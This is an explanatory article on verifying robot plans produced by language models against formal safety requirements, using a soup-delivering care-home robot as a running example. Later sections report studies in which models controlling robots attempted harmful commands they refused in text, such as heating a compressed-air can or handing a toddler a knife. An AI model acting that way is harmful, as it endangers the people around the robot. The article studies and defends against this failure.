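# Checking instructions from language models against formal safety requirements in robotics

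## How language models direct robots, and what a formal check is

For most of their history, robots have run programs that engineers wrote in advance for one job. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have been using language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, to turn instructions in ordinary words into something a robot can carry out. A nurse or a warehouse clerk can then direct a robot without learning to program it. But the model generates new behaviour for each instruction, so no engineer has reviewed it, and output that reads fluently can still be dangerous.

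Formal verification, a branch of computer science long applied to computer chips and critical software, can automate the reviewing. An engineer takes a requirement, which is a statement of what must be true in the world, and writes it in a formal language, where every expression has an exact meaning. The written version is called the specification. A checking program then determines whether a proposed behaviour meets the specification in every situation that a mathematical model of the surroundings allows, whereas testing covers only the situations that somebody tried.

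It is still unclear how well this carries over to machines directed by language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of software agents and robots and concludes that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

### A robot that delivers soup

Suppose that a care home owns a small wheeled robot that can carry a bowl. The robot knows four places, which lie in a row:

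dock – kitchen – corridor – room 4

The only way from the kitchen to room 4 is through the corridor, where residents walk. The robot has a person detector, a program trained to find people in camera images. A nurse tells the robot, "Bring the soup from the kitchen to room 4, and never enter the corridor while someone is in it."

The sentence contains a job and a restriction on how to do it. A person would easily understand both. Whether a machine can check the restriction before the robot sets off depends first on what the language model produces from the sentence.

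### What the model hands to the robot

The model may produce a single choice from a menu of skills, a plan, a program, or a stream of movements.

The menu is the oldest of these arrangements. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, a system in which the robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description in words. For every skill, the language model estimates the probability that the skill is useful for the instruction, and a separate value function estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at it from its current state. The system combines the two numbers, runs the skill with the best score, adds that skill to the text of the query and asks the model again. With the robot at the dock, "pick up the soup" would score well for usefulness but close to zero for feasibility, so the system would choose "go to the kitchen". The raw feasibility estimates did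 not behave like probabilities, so the developers had to rescale them between the value for an impossible skill and the value for a successful one.

In this setup, only the menu of actions exists in advance. A checker can compare each choice with a rule when the model makes it, and can refuse "enter the corridor" while the detector reports a person. It cannot check the later actions because the model has not chosen them yet.

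Current products still work this way, though the functions a model can call are now known as "tools". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that completes tasks by calling tools that developers have declared, such as a robot's navigation functions. In the demonstration, the model sends Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for the physical world, notes that such a call takes effect as soon as the model makes it. The transcript therefore records decisions that have already taken effect, so it can help explain a failure but is of little use in preventing one.

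A plan sets out the whole sequence of actions before the robot moves. Dantas and colleagues define it as a finite sequence of actions from the set available to the agent, each paired with the state that precedes it. For the soup robot, the obvious plan is to go to the kitchen, pick up the soup, go to the corridor and go to room 4. Anyone can read this plan, and a machine can compare it with a rule. The comparison immediately reveals a fault. Because the list has no branches, the robot enters the corridor at the third action regardless of who is there.

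Many systems never produce output that a machine could check so directly. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, object that systems using a language model as the complete planner skip the symbolic representation that would allow verification before execution. In their system, the language model only translates the instruction into a logical formula. A conventional planner then derives a plan that satisfies the formula by construction.

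A program can contain the branches that a list lacks. The approach goes back to Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes Python code that queries perception functions, does the geometry and calls the robot's control functions. For the soup it might write this:

```
go_to("kitchen")
pick_up("soup")
while person_in("corridor"):
    wait()
go_to("corridor")
go_to("room 4")
```

The six-line program has an unlimited number of possible runs, one for each length of time that somebody might stay in the corridor. This makes it harder to check than a list, since the checker has to account for every run, but the check is also more valuable. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), code makes planning logic "explicit and testable", although reliability still depends on the functions available to the program and on explicit checks that each action's preconditions hold. Li and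 colleagues add that a program remains available after the run that produced it, so an engineer can find the faulty routine, change it and compare the two versions.

Language models have become good at writing robot control code. Programs from Code as Policies succeeded 80% of the time on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, compared with 64% for a planner that worked in plain sentences. Li and colleagues report that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has since reached 99.0% on *CaP-Bench*, a benchmark of how well language models write robot control programs. These scores count finished tasks and don't measure whether the robot kept out of an occupied corridor on the way. Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence about what programs do is increasingly the scarce thing.

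Lastly, the model can produce movements directly. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements, with no readable plan in between. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs and fingers, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more capable successor in November. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) mainly distinguishes models of this kind, which predict actions from frozen network weights, from agents that write executable programs. An engineer can inspect the weights before the robot moves, but none of them refers to a place such as a corridor, so there is no readable plan to check in advance. The engineer can still monitor the robot as it runs or, with much more difficulty, reason about the network as a mathematical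 object.

How well a language model performs depends heavily on which of these ways it is connected to a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose models controlling simulated and real robots through different interfaces. When the models had to command an arm's motions themselves on kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when supervising a pretrained vision-language-action model, though the combination still did worse overall than that model alone. Adding a readable layer may therefore reduce performance. The loss seems to be shrinking, since early supervisors lost most of the pretrained model's performance and the best recent ones retain most of it.

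Developers often combine these arrangements in layers. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and leaves motor control to a vision-language-action model. If the soup robot had the same design, its top layer would contain a readable step such as "go to the corridor", and a neural network would decide how to move the wheels in response. A check of the top layer assumes that the robot's movements match the name of the step.

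### States, traces and temporal logic

To compare a behaviour with a rule, a checker needs both in mathematical form. The building blocks are atomic propositions, basic statements that are either true or false at any moment. The soup robot needs five:

- k: the robot is in the kitchen
- c: the robot is in the corridor
- r: the robot is in room 4
- h: the robot is holding the soup
- p: the detector reports a person in the corridor

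A state is a snapshot of the system, and for the purposes of the logic it comes down to a list of which propositions are true. When the robot is at the dock with nobody about, all five are false. A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces. Here is the trace of an uneventful delivery in which somebody crosses the corridor while the robot waits in the kitchen, with each state written as the set of its true propositions:

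{ }, {k}, {k, h}, {k, h, p}, {k, h}, {c, h}, {r, h}

The nurse was talking about people, but the proposition p is deliberately about the detector's report. A robot can act only on what it senses, so its specification has to refer to things the robot can sense or control.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time.

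| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds now and in every later state | G ¬c: the robot never enters the corridor |
| F φ | φ holds now or in some later state | F h: at some point the robot holds the soup |
| X φ | φ holds in the next state | X k: one step from now the robot is in the kitchen |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that | ¬c U h: the robot stays out of the corridor until it has the soup |

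The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, including ones that contain further operators.

A few rules determine whether a trace satisfies a formula. The states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An atomic proposition is true at position *i* if it is true in state *i*, and the Boolean connectives have their usual meanings. X φ is true at *i* if φ is true at *i* + 1. F φ is true at *i* if φ is true at some position from *i* onward, and G φ if φ is true at every such position. φ U ψ is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*. The trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 0. Logicians write this with a double turnstile, as trace ⊨ φ.

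These rules do not refer to clock time, so whoever builds the model has to decide what counts as a step, such as a tenth of a second or one completed action.

The rules are also defined for traces that never end, but deliveries do end. One remedy, used here for the soup robot, is to repeat the last state forever, as if the robot stayed in room 4. Dantas and colleagues instead use a version of LTL for finite traces. The two methods can give different results. In the finite version, X φ is false in the last state because there is no next state, so a rule containing X may count as broken only because the run stopped.

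### The instruction as two formulas

The nurse's job becomes the formula

F(r ∧ h)

At some point the robot is in room 4 and is holding the soup. This statement no longer mentions the kitchen. In this care home the robot can pick up soup only in the kitchen, and that fact belongs in the description of the surroundings.

The restriction becomes the safety clause

G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. ¬c ∧ p means that the robot is outside the corridor and the detector reports somebody in it. The arrow and X ¬c require the robot, in that case, to still be outside in the next state. The G in front applies this requirement throughout the run. The formula uses X because a decision the robot makes in one state takes effect in the next. The clause forbids the robot from entering an occupied corridor but lets it stay if somebody walks in while it is already inside,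 which may or may not be what the nurse meant.

The uneventful delivery above satisfies both formulas. Its final state makes r ∧ h true. The condition ¬c ∧ p holds only in the fourth state, {k, h, p}, and in the fifth the robot is still in the kitchen. Now let the robot be impatient:

{ }, {k}, {k, h}, {k, h, p}, {c, h, p}, {r, h}

This trace satisfies F(r ∧ h), and the soup arrives a step earlier. But it violates the safety clause, because the robot was outside the corridor when a person was reported and was inside it in the next state.

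### Safety and liveness

One formula is a safety property and the other, F(r ∧ h), is a liveness property, terms Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A trace that violates one does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo the violation. The impatient robot's run, for example, breaks the clause as soon as the robot enters the corridor. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. A robot that has stood in the kitchen for a week has not yet violated F(r ∧ h), because it might still deliver the soup.

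Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove a safety property, the engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, the engineer has to show progress, typically by finding a quantity, such as the number of actions left in the delivery, that shrinks until the good thing happens.

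The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. "The soup arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property because a run breaks it at a definite moment, when ten minutes are up and room 4 has no soup. The requirement that a robot eventually bring someone a vital medicine is a liveness property, even though that person's life may depend on it.

A specification usually needs both families, because a safety property alone is often easy to satisfy. A robot that never leaves its dock obeys the corridor clause. The two families can also conflict, as in the soup example. If somebody stands in the corridor forever and the detector keeps reporting it, the robot can never enter, and since the corridor is the only way to room 4, no behaviour satisfies both formulas. A proof that the soup arrives must therefore assume something about people, for instance that the corridor always eventually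 becomes free again, which is G F ¬p in LTL.

### What a successful check establishes

Such assumptions belong to the environment model, the formal description of what the surroundings may do. For the soup robot, this model contains the map, the effect of each action (after "pick up the soup" in the kitchen, h is true), and the ways p may change from one state to the next. Every result of a formal check then has the form *given this environment model, this plan or program meets this specification*. This means that every trace the plan or program can produce in the model satisfies the formula.

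The six-line program shows why this condition matters. If the environment model treats the last look at the corridor and the move into it as a single step, the program passes the safety clause. Its loop ends only in a state where p is false, and the clause allows the robot to enter next from such a state. If the model instead lets one step pass between the look and the move, the program fails the specification, because it can produce the sequence {k, h}, {k, h, p}, {c, h, p}, in which the robot looks, somebody steps into the corridor, and the robot drives in anyway. Which result applies to the real robot depends on how quickly it moves after looking, and this has to be learned from the hardware because logic can't establish it.

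Tests provide a different kind of evidence from formal checks. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. This finding comes from real behaviour, so it doesn't depend on an accurate environment model, but it covers only the situations in the trial. A formal check covers every trace in its model, including ones nobody would have thought to stage, but nothing outside the model. Li and colleagues likewise caution that formal methods give precise guarantees, but only relative to a specification and a model of the system.

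A robot can therefore cause harm even when the proof is correct, because the specification, the model or the sensing may be at fault.

The specification may not express what people wanted. The formulas cover the corridor because the nurse mentioned it, but they do not cover a resident standing just inside the door of room 4. Dantas and colleagues describe every stage, from specification through verification to enforcement, as fragile, beginning with specifications that do not carry the intended meaning.

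The environment model may be inaccurate. On the map, the robot is either in the kitchen or in the corridor, but the real robot may brake late on a wet floor and stop partly in both. If "wait" keeps the robot exactly where it is in the model, the proof does not cover a robot that slides while waiting.

Finally, the propositions may not match the facts they stand for. Quartey and colleagues name misclassification by the object detector as the main source of error when their robot matches the words of an instruction to real things. If a resident stands behind a laundry trolley and the detector misses her, the robot records p as false and drives in, and the trace still satisfies both formulas.

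## Deciding what the robot must never do and must always do

The corridor rule in the soup example exists only because one nurse thought of it. A colleague in a hurry might just say "Bring the soup to room 4", but the residents in the corridor would need the same protection. So the care home has to set some rules before anyone gives the robot an instruction. These rules, called standing requirements, apply to every instruction, and a checker compares each new plan with them as well as with the instruction's own requirements.

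### From a hazard to a requirement

Designers of machinery already have a method for finding such rules. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for machines in general. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exposes a person to a hazard, and a hazardous event can cause harm. A bowl of hot soup is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. A resident standing beside the bowl is in a hazardous situation, and the bowl tipping over is a hazardous event.

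The designer starts by determining the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from each, decides which risks need reducing, and reduces them. ISO assumes that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, so the absence of past accidents does not justify leaving them out.

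The scalding formula needs a new atomic proposition, t, which is true when a sensor under the bowl reads more than 50 °C. That limit is invented for this example, and a real care home would have to take its limit from medical data on burns.

| | Scalding | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Soup hot enough to burn | A moving robot |
| Hazardous situation | A resident is within reach of the bowl | A resident and the robot are both in the corridor |
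| Hazardous event | The bowl tips when the robot brakes | The robot runs into the resident |
| Harm | A burn | A fall and a broken hip |
| Standing requirement | Soup hotter than 50 °C never touches a resident | The robot never enters the corridor while a resident is in it |
| Specification | G((k ∧ h ∧ t) → X k) | G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c) |

The scalding formula requires the robot to stay in the kitchen while it is holding soup that is too hot. The collision formula is the nurse's clause from the previous section, but it now applies even when nobody mentions the corridor.

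A formula is rarely the best protection. ISO prefers design changes first, then guards and protective devices for the remaining risks, then warnings and instructions for users. If the kitchen served the soup at 50 °C, the robot would not need the scalding rule. A locking lid would also help, and would work even if the software failed.

The designer usually has to repeat the steps, because one protective measure can interfere with another. Hard braking prevents collisions but tips the bowl. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when a resident enters the corridor while it is there, which the nurse's clause doesn't specify. The home could require the robot to stop, but someone could trip over the stationary robot, so the designer would have to assess that hazard too.

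### Requirement, assumption and specification

The requirements in the table are about residents and soup, while the formulas are about sensor readings and the robot's position. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, set out what justifies the step from one to the other. A requirement describes how people want the world to be. A specification describes how the machine should behave at its boundary with the world. Between them stand facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, now often called domain assumptions. The engineer has to show that

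domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left.

Their example is a turnstile at a zoo, where the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments. The controlling computer can lock and unlock the barrier, and it can detect coins and visitors' pushes on the barrier, but not entries. It cannot make people pay, so it must stop them from entering once the payments are used up. This relies on the turnstile's mechanism, since visitors must push the barrier to enter and cannot push it when it is locked. Hydraulic damping also keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the computer has that long to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last payment. If a mechanic removed the damper, the software would still meet its specification, but some visitors could get in without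 paying.

The same argument works for the corridor. Let q mean that a person really is in the corridor, whatever the detector reports.

| Kind of statement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | G((¬c ∧ X c) → X ¬q) | When the robot moves into the corridor, nobody is there as it arrives |
| Specification | G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c) | If the robot is outside and the detector reports a person, the robot is still outside in the next state |
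| Detection assumption | G(q → p) | The detector reports anyone who is in the corridor |
| Timing assumption | G((¬c ∧ X c ∧ X q) → q) | If somebody is in the corridor as the robot arrives, somebody was there one step earlier |

Suppose the robot enters the corridor while a person is there. The timing assumption implies that somebody was in the corridor one step earlier, when the robot was still outside. The detection assumption implies that the detector reported a person at that step. The specification then kept the robot outside at the next step, which contradicts our supposition, so the requirement holds.

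The proof fails if either assumption is false. The resident behind the laundry trolley violates the detection assumption, and somebody who steps in just after the robot has looked violates the timing assumption. If engineers write these assumptions down, they at least know what to measure.

The specification is also stricter than the requirement. If the detector mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot must wait outside the corridor even though nobody is in it. Jackson and Zave needed a similar strengthening in their turnstile example and call it inevitable, since the machine has to act on the events it can detect.

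Jackson and Zave give three tests that a requirement must pass to count as a specification. First, it may mention only things that the machine shares with its surroundings, which rules out q. Second, it may constrain only what the machine directly controls. Even the corridor clause fails this test, because the software commands only the motors, and a wet floor may carry the robot further. The full argument therefore needs another assumption about the brakes. Third, its conditions may depend only on the present and the past. The delivery formula F(r ∧ h) fails this test, since the robot cannot decide what to do now by consulting a later state. Instead of requiring that paying visitors get in, Jackson and Zave's turnstile specification requires the computer to unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds. For the soup, a plan replaces the delivery formula by fixing the next action at each point.

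Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification should let the implementer build the machine without any further knowledge of its environment. With a good specification, the safety of a plan written by a language model doesn't depend on whether the model has information about the frail people who use the corridor.

### What the robot standards supply

Two further standards deal specifically with robots. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" such as the soup robot. SafeGate, a system that screens instructions, takes its hazard categories from this standard. The 2014 edition is still current. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, widens the scope to service robots in homes and businesses and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO 12100 is also under revision, and a third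 draft of BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) went out for comment in July.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, is the standard's first major revision since 2011. According to OEM Magazine, it makes explicit the requirements for safety-related control functions that were previously implied. It also incorporates the rules from ISO/TS 15066 on people working alongside robots. The standard does not apply to a care home, but an engineer there can still use its method for calculating safe distances.

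Clauses about speed, distance and zones are easy to write as formulas. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has headings for speed control, limits to operational spaces and the sensing of objects. If v is the robot's speed in metres per second, a speed limit for the corridor is G(c → v ≤ 0.5), where v ≤ 0.5 is treated as an atomic proposition. For a forbidden zone such as the medicine store, the formula is G ¬z, where z means that the robot is in the store.

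Finding a numerical safety limit can be harder than writing the formula that uses it. In 2014, ISO warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. ISO/TS 15066 later supplied limits for contact with various parts of the body, but they come from tests on healthy adults and are a poor guide to what a ninety-year-old can withstand.

Other clauses are hard to translate for different reasons. The draft lists mental stress as a hazard, but distress is a state of mind that the robot cannot sense. An engineer can only write a rule against something that tends to cause distress, such as the robot entering a bedroom at night. The link between the rule and distress is then a domain assumption, and the way to test it is to ask the residents.

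Dignity lies outside the method altogether, because ISO 12100 counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm. If the home doesn't want the robot rolling in while a nurse is washing somebody, it has to add that requirement itself. (The standard also excludes damage to property and domestic animals, so the home's cat needs separate consideration.)

Foreseeable misuse belongs in the engineer's model of the environment, because it is not a property of the robot's behaviour. Residents will hang a bag on the robot or lean on it to get up, and a proof that omits these actions holds only if nobody does them.

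ISO 13482 lists hazards due to "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". This clause is the most obviously relevant to language models, but it may be the hardest to turn into a formal requirement, because whether a decision is correct depends on what the person giving the instruction meant.

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. The residents in the corridor are bystanders because they did not request the soup delivery. The standards do not replace the home's own hazard analysis, whatever their legal weight.

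### Writing requirements in a restricted language

Few people who understand care homes can write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets them write in FRETish, a restricted form of English that the tool translates into formulas. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields: a scope, a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The corridor clause looks like this:

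```
whenever (!in_corridor & person_reported) the robot shall
at the next timepoint satisfy !in_corridor
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The engineer still has to choose the words carefully. In FRETish, "when" triggers a requirement only at the moment its condition becomes true, whereas "whenever" applies it in every state where the condition holds. Take this trace:

{k, h}, {k, h, p}, {k, h, p}, {c, h, p}

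With "when", the detector's first report means the robot must be outside in the third state, and it is. The condition does not become true again, so the robot may then drive in while the person is still there. With "whenever", the same trace violates the requirement. FRET explains the meaning of each sentence in words and diagrams, but someone has to read them to notice the difference.

To fill in the timing field, the writer must also decide when a requirement has to hold, which ordinary prose can leave unclear. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an aerospace requirement that a system's output "will be set" to one of four values. This meant that the output would eventually be set, but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote a formula requiring it to be set immediately. Across 112 such requirements, GPT-4o recovered 98.5% of the atomic propositions,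 but only 49 of its formulas were correct.

Engineers can also use a catalogue of ready-made formulas for mobile robots. In 2019, Claudio Menghi and colleagues published 22 specification patterns for robotic missions, based on 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature. The engineer picks a pattern and fills in the places and events. The corridor clause is an example of their "prompt reaction" pattern, G(a → X b), which means that whenever a occurs, b must follow in the next state. The patterns for visiting places distinguish meanings that English leaves ambiguous. F(k ∧ F r) requires the robot to visit the kitchen and later room 4, but it also allows a visit to room 4 before the kitchen. Adding ¬r U k forbids the earlier visit.

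Both tools take time to use, because someone has to define every name, such as "in_corridor", in terms of the robot's sensors, and then choose a timing or a pattern for each requirement. Staff cannot enter a requirement like "the robot shall be considerate in the corridor" until they agree on what counts as considerate. This is slow, but otherwise their disagreement would come out after the robot was in use.

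### Having a language model find the requirements

Standards and project documents are long, so researchers have tried having language models read them. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro on informal descriptions of three systems, including a robot that delivers coffee. Gemini first listed the requirements in each description. It then discarded those that the formal model of the system could not express, and translated the rest into queries for UPPAAL, a verification tool. The researchers wrote 71 reference requirements by hand.

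The model missed 28 of the 71 requirements, including guarantees that a task finishes, conditions that prevent endless loops, and the detection of failures. It also added plausible constraints that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance. The omissions are worse for safety, because a reviewer can strike out an invented requirement, but nothing on the page shows that one is missing.

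The later stages went better. The model kept 49 of the 52 requirements that were suitable for verification and wrongly let through 5 of the 19 that were not. Of its 72 queries, 69 compiled and 56 counted as correct, though a second language model judged 31 of those. Each stage started from the hand-written answers, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of the whole pipeline. If the errors at each stage were independent, fewer than half of the original requirements would become correct queries.

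Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, started from a standard instead. They prompted a language model to act as a senior safety expert and interpret ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems. The result was a single condition on the distance d between a person and the robot:

d ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

Here v_max is the greatest speed at which the two can approach each other, T_stop is the delay between the camera image and the stop signal, and d_offset is a margin for braking, for example 1.5 times the braking distance. The language model is not used once the robot is running. In tests on two small redundant computers, the delay never exceeded 58 milliseconds. The researchers measured how quickly the system detected faults, but they did not test whether the condition accurately represented the standard.

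A calculation with the soup robot suggests that somebody should check the extracted condition. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and brakes gently to keep the soup in the bowl, so it needs 0.2 metres and 0.8 seconds to stop. A resident walks towards it at 1 metre per second. The condition requires a distance of 1.5 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.2, or about 0.39 metres. But the resident covers 0.8 metres while the robot is braking, and reaches it while it is still moving. The corresponding formula in ISO/TS 15066 counts the person's movement during the braking time as well as during the delay, which alone raises the required distance to about 1.1 metres. A syntax check would not catch this error.

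On this evidence, a language model is useful for reviewing a hazard analysis, because it may find something the analysis missed, but it cannot yet replace the analysis.

### Requirements on the person detector

The proof about the corridor assumed G(q → p), meaning that the detector reports everyone. No trained detector does this, so the engineer has to replace the assumption with one a detector can meet. Andreas Vogelsang and Markus Borg interviewed four data scientists in 2019 and concluded that requirements engineers now need to understand the performance measures used in machine learning.

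Suppose that the corridor is occupied on six deliveries a day, and that the home will tolerate one wrong entry in ten years. The robot may then enter wrongly in only one of about 21,900 waits. A detector that misses a person in one image out of a thousand is not good enough. If the robot looks ten times a second and a resident takes thirty seconds to pass, the detector must find her in 300 images, and the program sends the robot in at the first miss. If the misses were independent, the chance of a wrong entry would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26% for each wait. In practice misses tend to come in runs, which changes this figure, so the requirement should set the error rate per wait rather than per image. The engineer might also require twenty clear images in a row before the robot moves, which helps against isolated misses but not against the laundry trolley.

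An error rate means little without the conditions under which it applies, so the home has to state how dark the corridor may be, how far away a person may stand, and whether the detector must recognise people in wheelchairs or lying on the floor after a fall.

The training and test data need requirements for the same reason. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this robot, relevant images are taken from the height of its camera. A complete set includes walking frames and people on the floor, and accurate labels mark where each person is. If nearly all the images show staff in uniform, the set is unbalanced, and a good average score may hide poor results on residents.

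The specification can include some of the operating conditions. If l means that a light sensor reads below the level at which the home tested the detector, then G((¬c ∧ l) → X ¬c) prevents the robot from entering the corridor when it is too dark for the detector's error rate to apply.

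## Deciding whether an instruction may be carried out at all

A plan can satisfy all of the care home's standing requirements and still hurt somebody.

Suppose a nurse says, "Put the soup on the shelf in room 4." The soup has cooled to 45 °C and the corridor is empty, so the plan obeys both the scalding rule and the corridor rule. But the shelf also holds the power strip for the resident's bed, and the bowl may tip. The danger comes from combining soup, shelf and power strip, which are harmless separately.

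Other commands leave out a fact that determines whether the robot may carry them out. If somebody asks for "the bottle from the fridge", the bottle may hold juice or another resident's medicine. The robot has no atomic proposition for the contents, so the command cannot violate a safety formula about them.

The harm can also come after the robot has finished. Suppose a robot is told to move a resident's walking frame to the wall and does so without touching anyone. An hour later the resident gets up, reaches for the frame and falls. The trace satisfies every formula because it ended before the fall. Lindahl (2025) describes tests in which older language models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user.

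The home's rules could forbid each of these commands, but only if somebody had thought of the command first. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) lists ignorance of the danger and slips of the tongue, as well as ill intent, as causes of such commands. The system therefore has to check the instruction itself before any plan is made, and decide whether to proceed, ask or refuse.

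### How often models refuse unaided

The simplest approach is to let the language model decide, since its developers have already trained it to refuse harmful requests. In September 2026 Robocurve, an organisation that tests AI models on real robots, published RoboHarm, a test of five hazardous instructions such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counts only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of them, all on one task, stabbing a baby doll. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused twice in 100 trials. The third model, MolmoAct2, is a vision-language-action model and cannot refuse in words.

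The headline figure in Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, comes from GPT-6 Astra alone, which completed 60 of its 97 attempts. The other 37 should not be counted as refusals, because a robot that reaches for the screwdriver and drops it has still tried to carry out the instruction. RoboHarm used one wording per task, so its results are weak evidence about other instructions.

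Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, compared the same models in conversation and in control of a robot. Seven models refused 73% of the harmful requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 19% when they commanded the gripper of a simulated robot. Six of the models also commanded the gripper of a physical robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

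Missing information does not explain the drop. Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects on the table, including a can of compressed air and a stove burner. When asked for a plan in text, the models refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples. They never refused when they had the same list but controlled the arm. On the physical robot, the models did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 runs where they went ahead with this task, although the same models cite these dangers in conversation.

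In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in everyday scenes designed to bring out failures. The Claude models they tested were nearly always safe in written hypotheticals, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

One possible explanation is that nothing prompts the model to consider whether it should carry out the instruction. A typical control program repeatedly sends the model camera images and asks for the next movement towards the user's goal. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra three household commands, such as "put the knife in the toy basket", five times each. It attempted all 15 and completed four. Grover then showed the same model the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, and accepted all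 15 harmless commands used for comparison. The sample is small, the wording of each command already pointed to the hazard, and Grover ran the check on recorded images rather than in a live control loop. Even so, the large difference between the two results is a good argument for a separate screening step.

### From a hazard report to a decision

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured prompt to decide whether a command may be carried out. A language model splits the command into actions, people, objects and places, then labels it "forbidden" or "permissible" at three levels: law and social values, the rules of the organisation, and the individuals affected. For instance, a command to hand hot water to a two-year-old should be stopped at the individual level. On a benchmark of 621 commands, SafePlan reduced the acceptance of harmful ones by 90.5% compared with baseline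 models. The developers wrote the levels as logical formulas, but these are only part of the model's prompt, and no program evaluates them. If the model finds nothing wrong with a command, the command is permissible by default.

SafeGate, from the same group, separates finding hazards from deciding what to do about them. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, begin with a language model that receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person served and a statement of what the robot can do. The model looks for four categories of hazard at three levels, which makes twelve cells. At the first level it considers only the command, at the second it adds the surroundings, and at the third it adds the person. For the soup instruction, it might fill the cells like this:

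| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | The soup burns somebody | None | The robot cannot keep a full bowl level | The soup stands until it spoils |
| With the surroundings | The robot hits a resident in the corridor | The robot enters while a nurse is washing somebody | A laundry trolley blocks the camera's view | A spill leaves the corridor slippery |
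| With the recipient | She chokes on thin soup | The robot frightens her | She cannot lift the bowl off the robot | She has an allergic reaction later |

For each hazard it reports, the model also gives a severity, a confidence level, and a judgement of whether conditions on the robot's behaviour could prevent the harm. It lists missing information separately and marks each item as critical or not. The prompt instructs it to flag unknown facts about the person instead of assuming those facts are harmless.

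SafeGate next looks for a matching entry in a library of hazard templates, which people write in advance. A template contains conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that stop the robot. A template for hot liquids might require that *item* be no hotter than *limit* before the robot leaves the kitchen. Filling in "soup" and "50 °C" gives the scalding rule from the previous section. If no template fits, SafeGate marks the hazard as unmatched.

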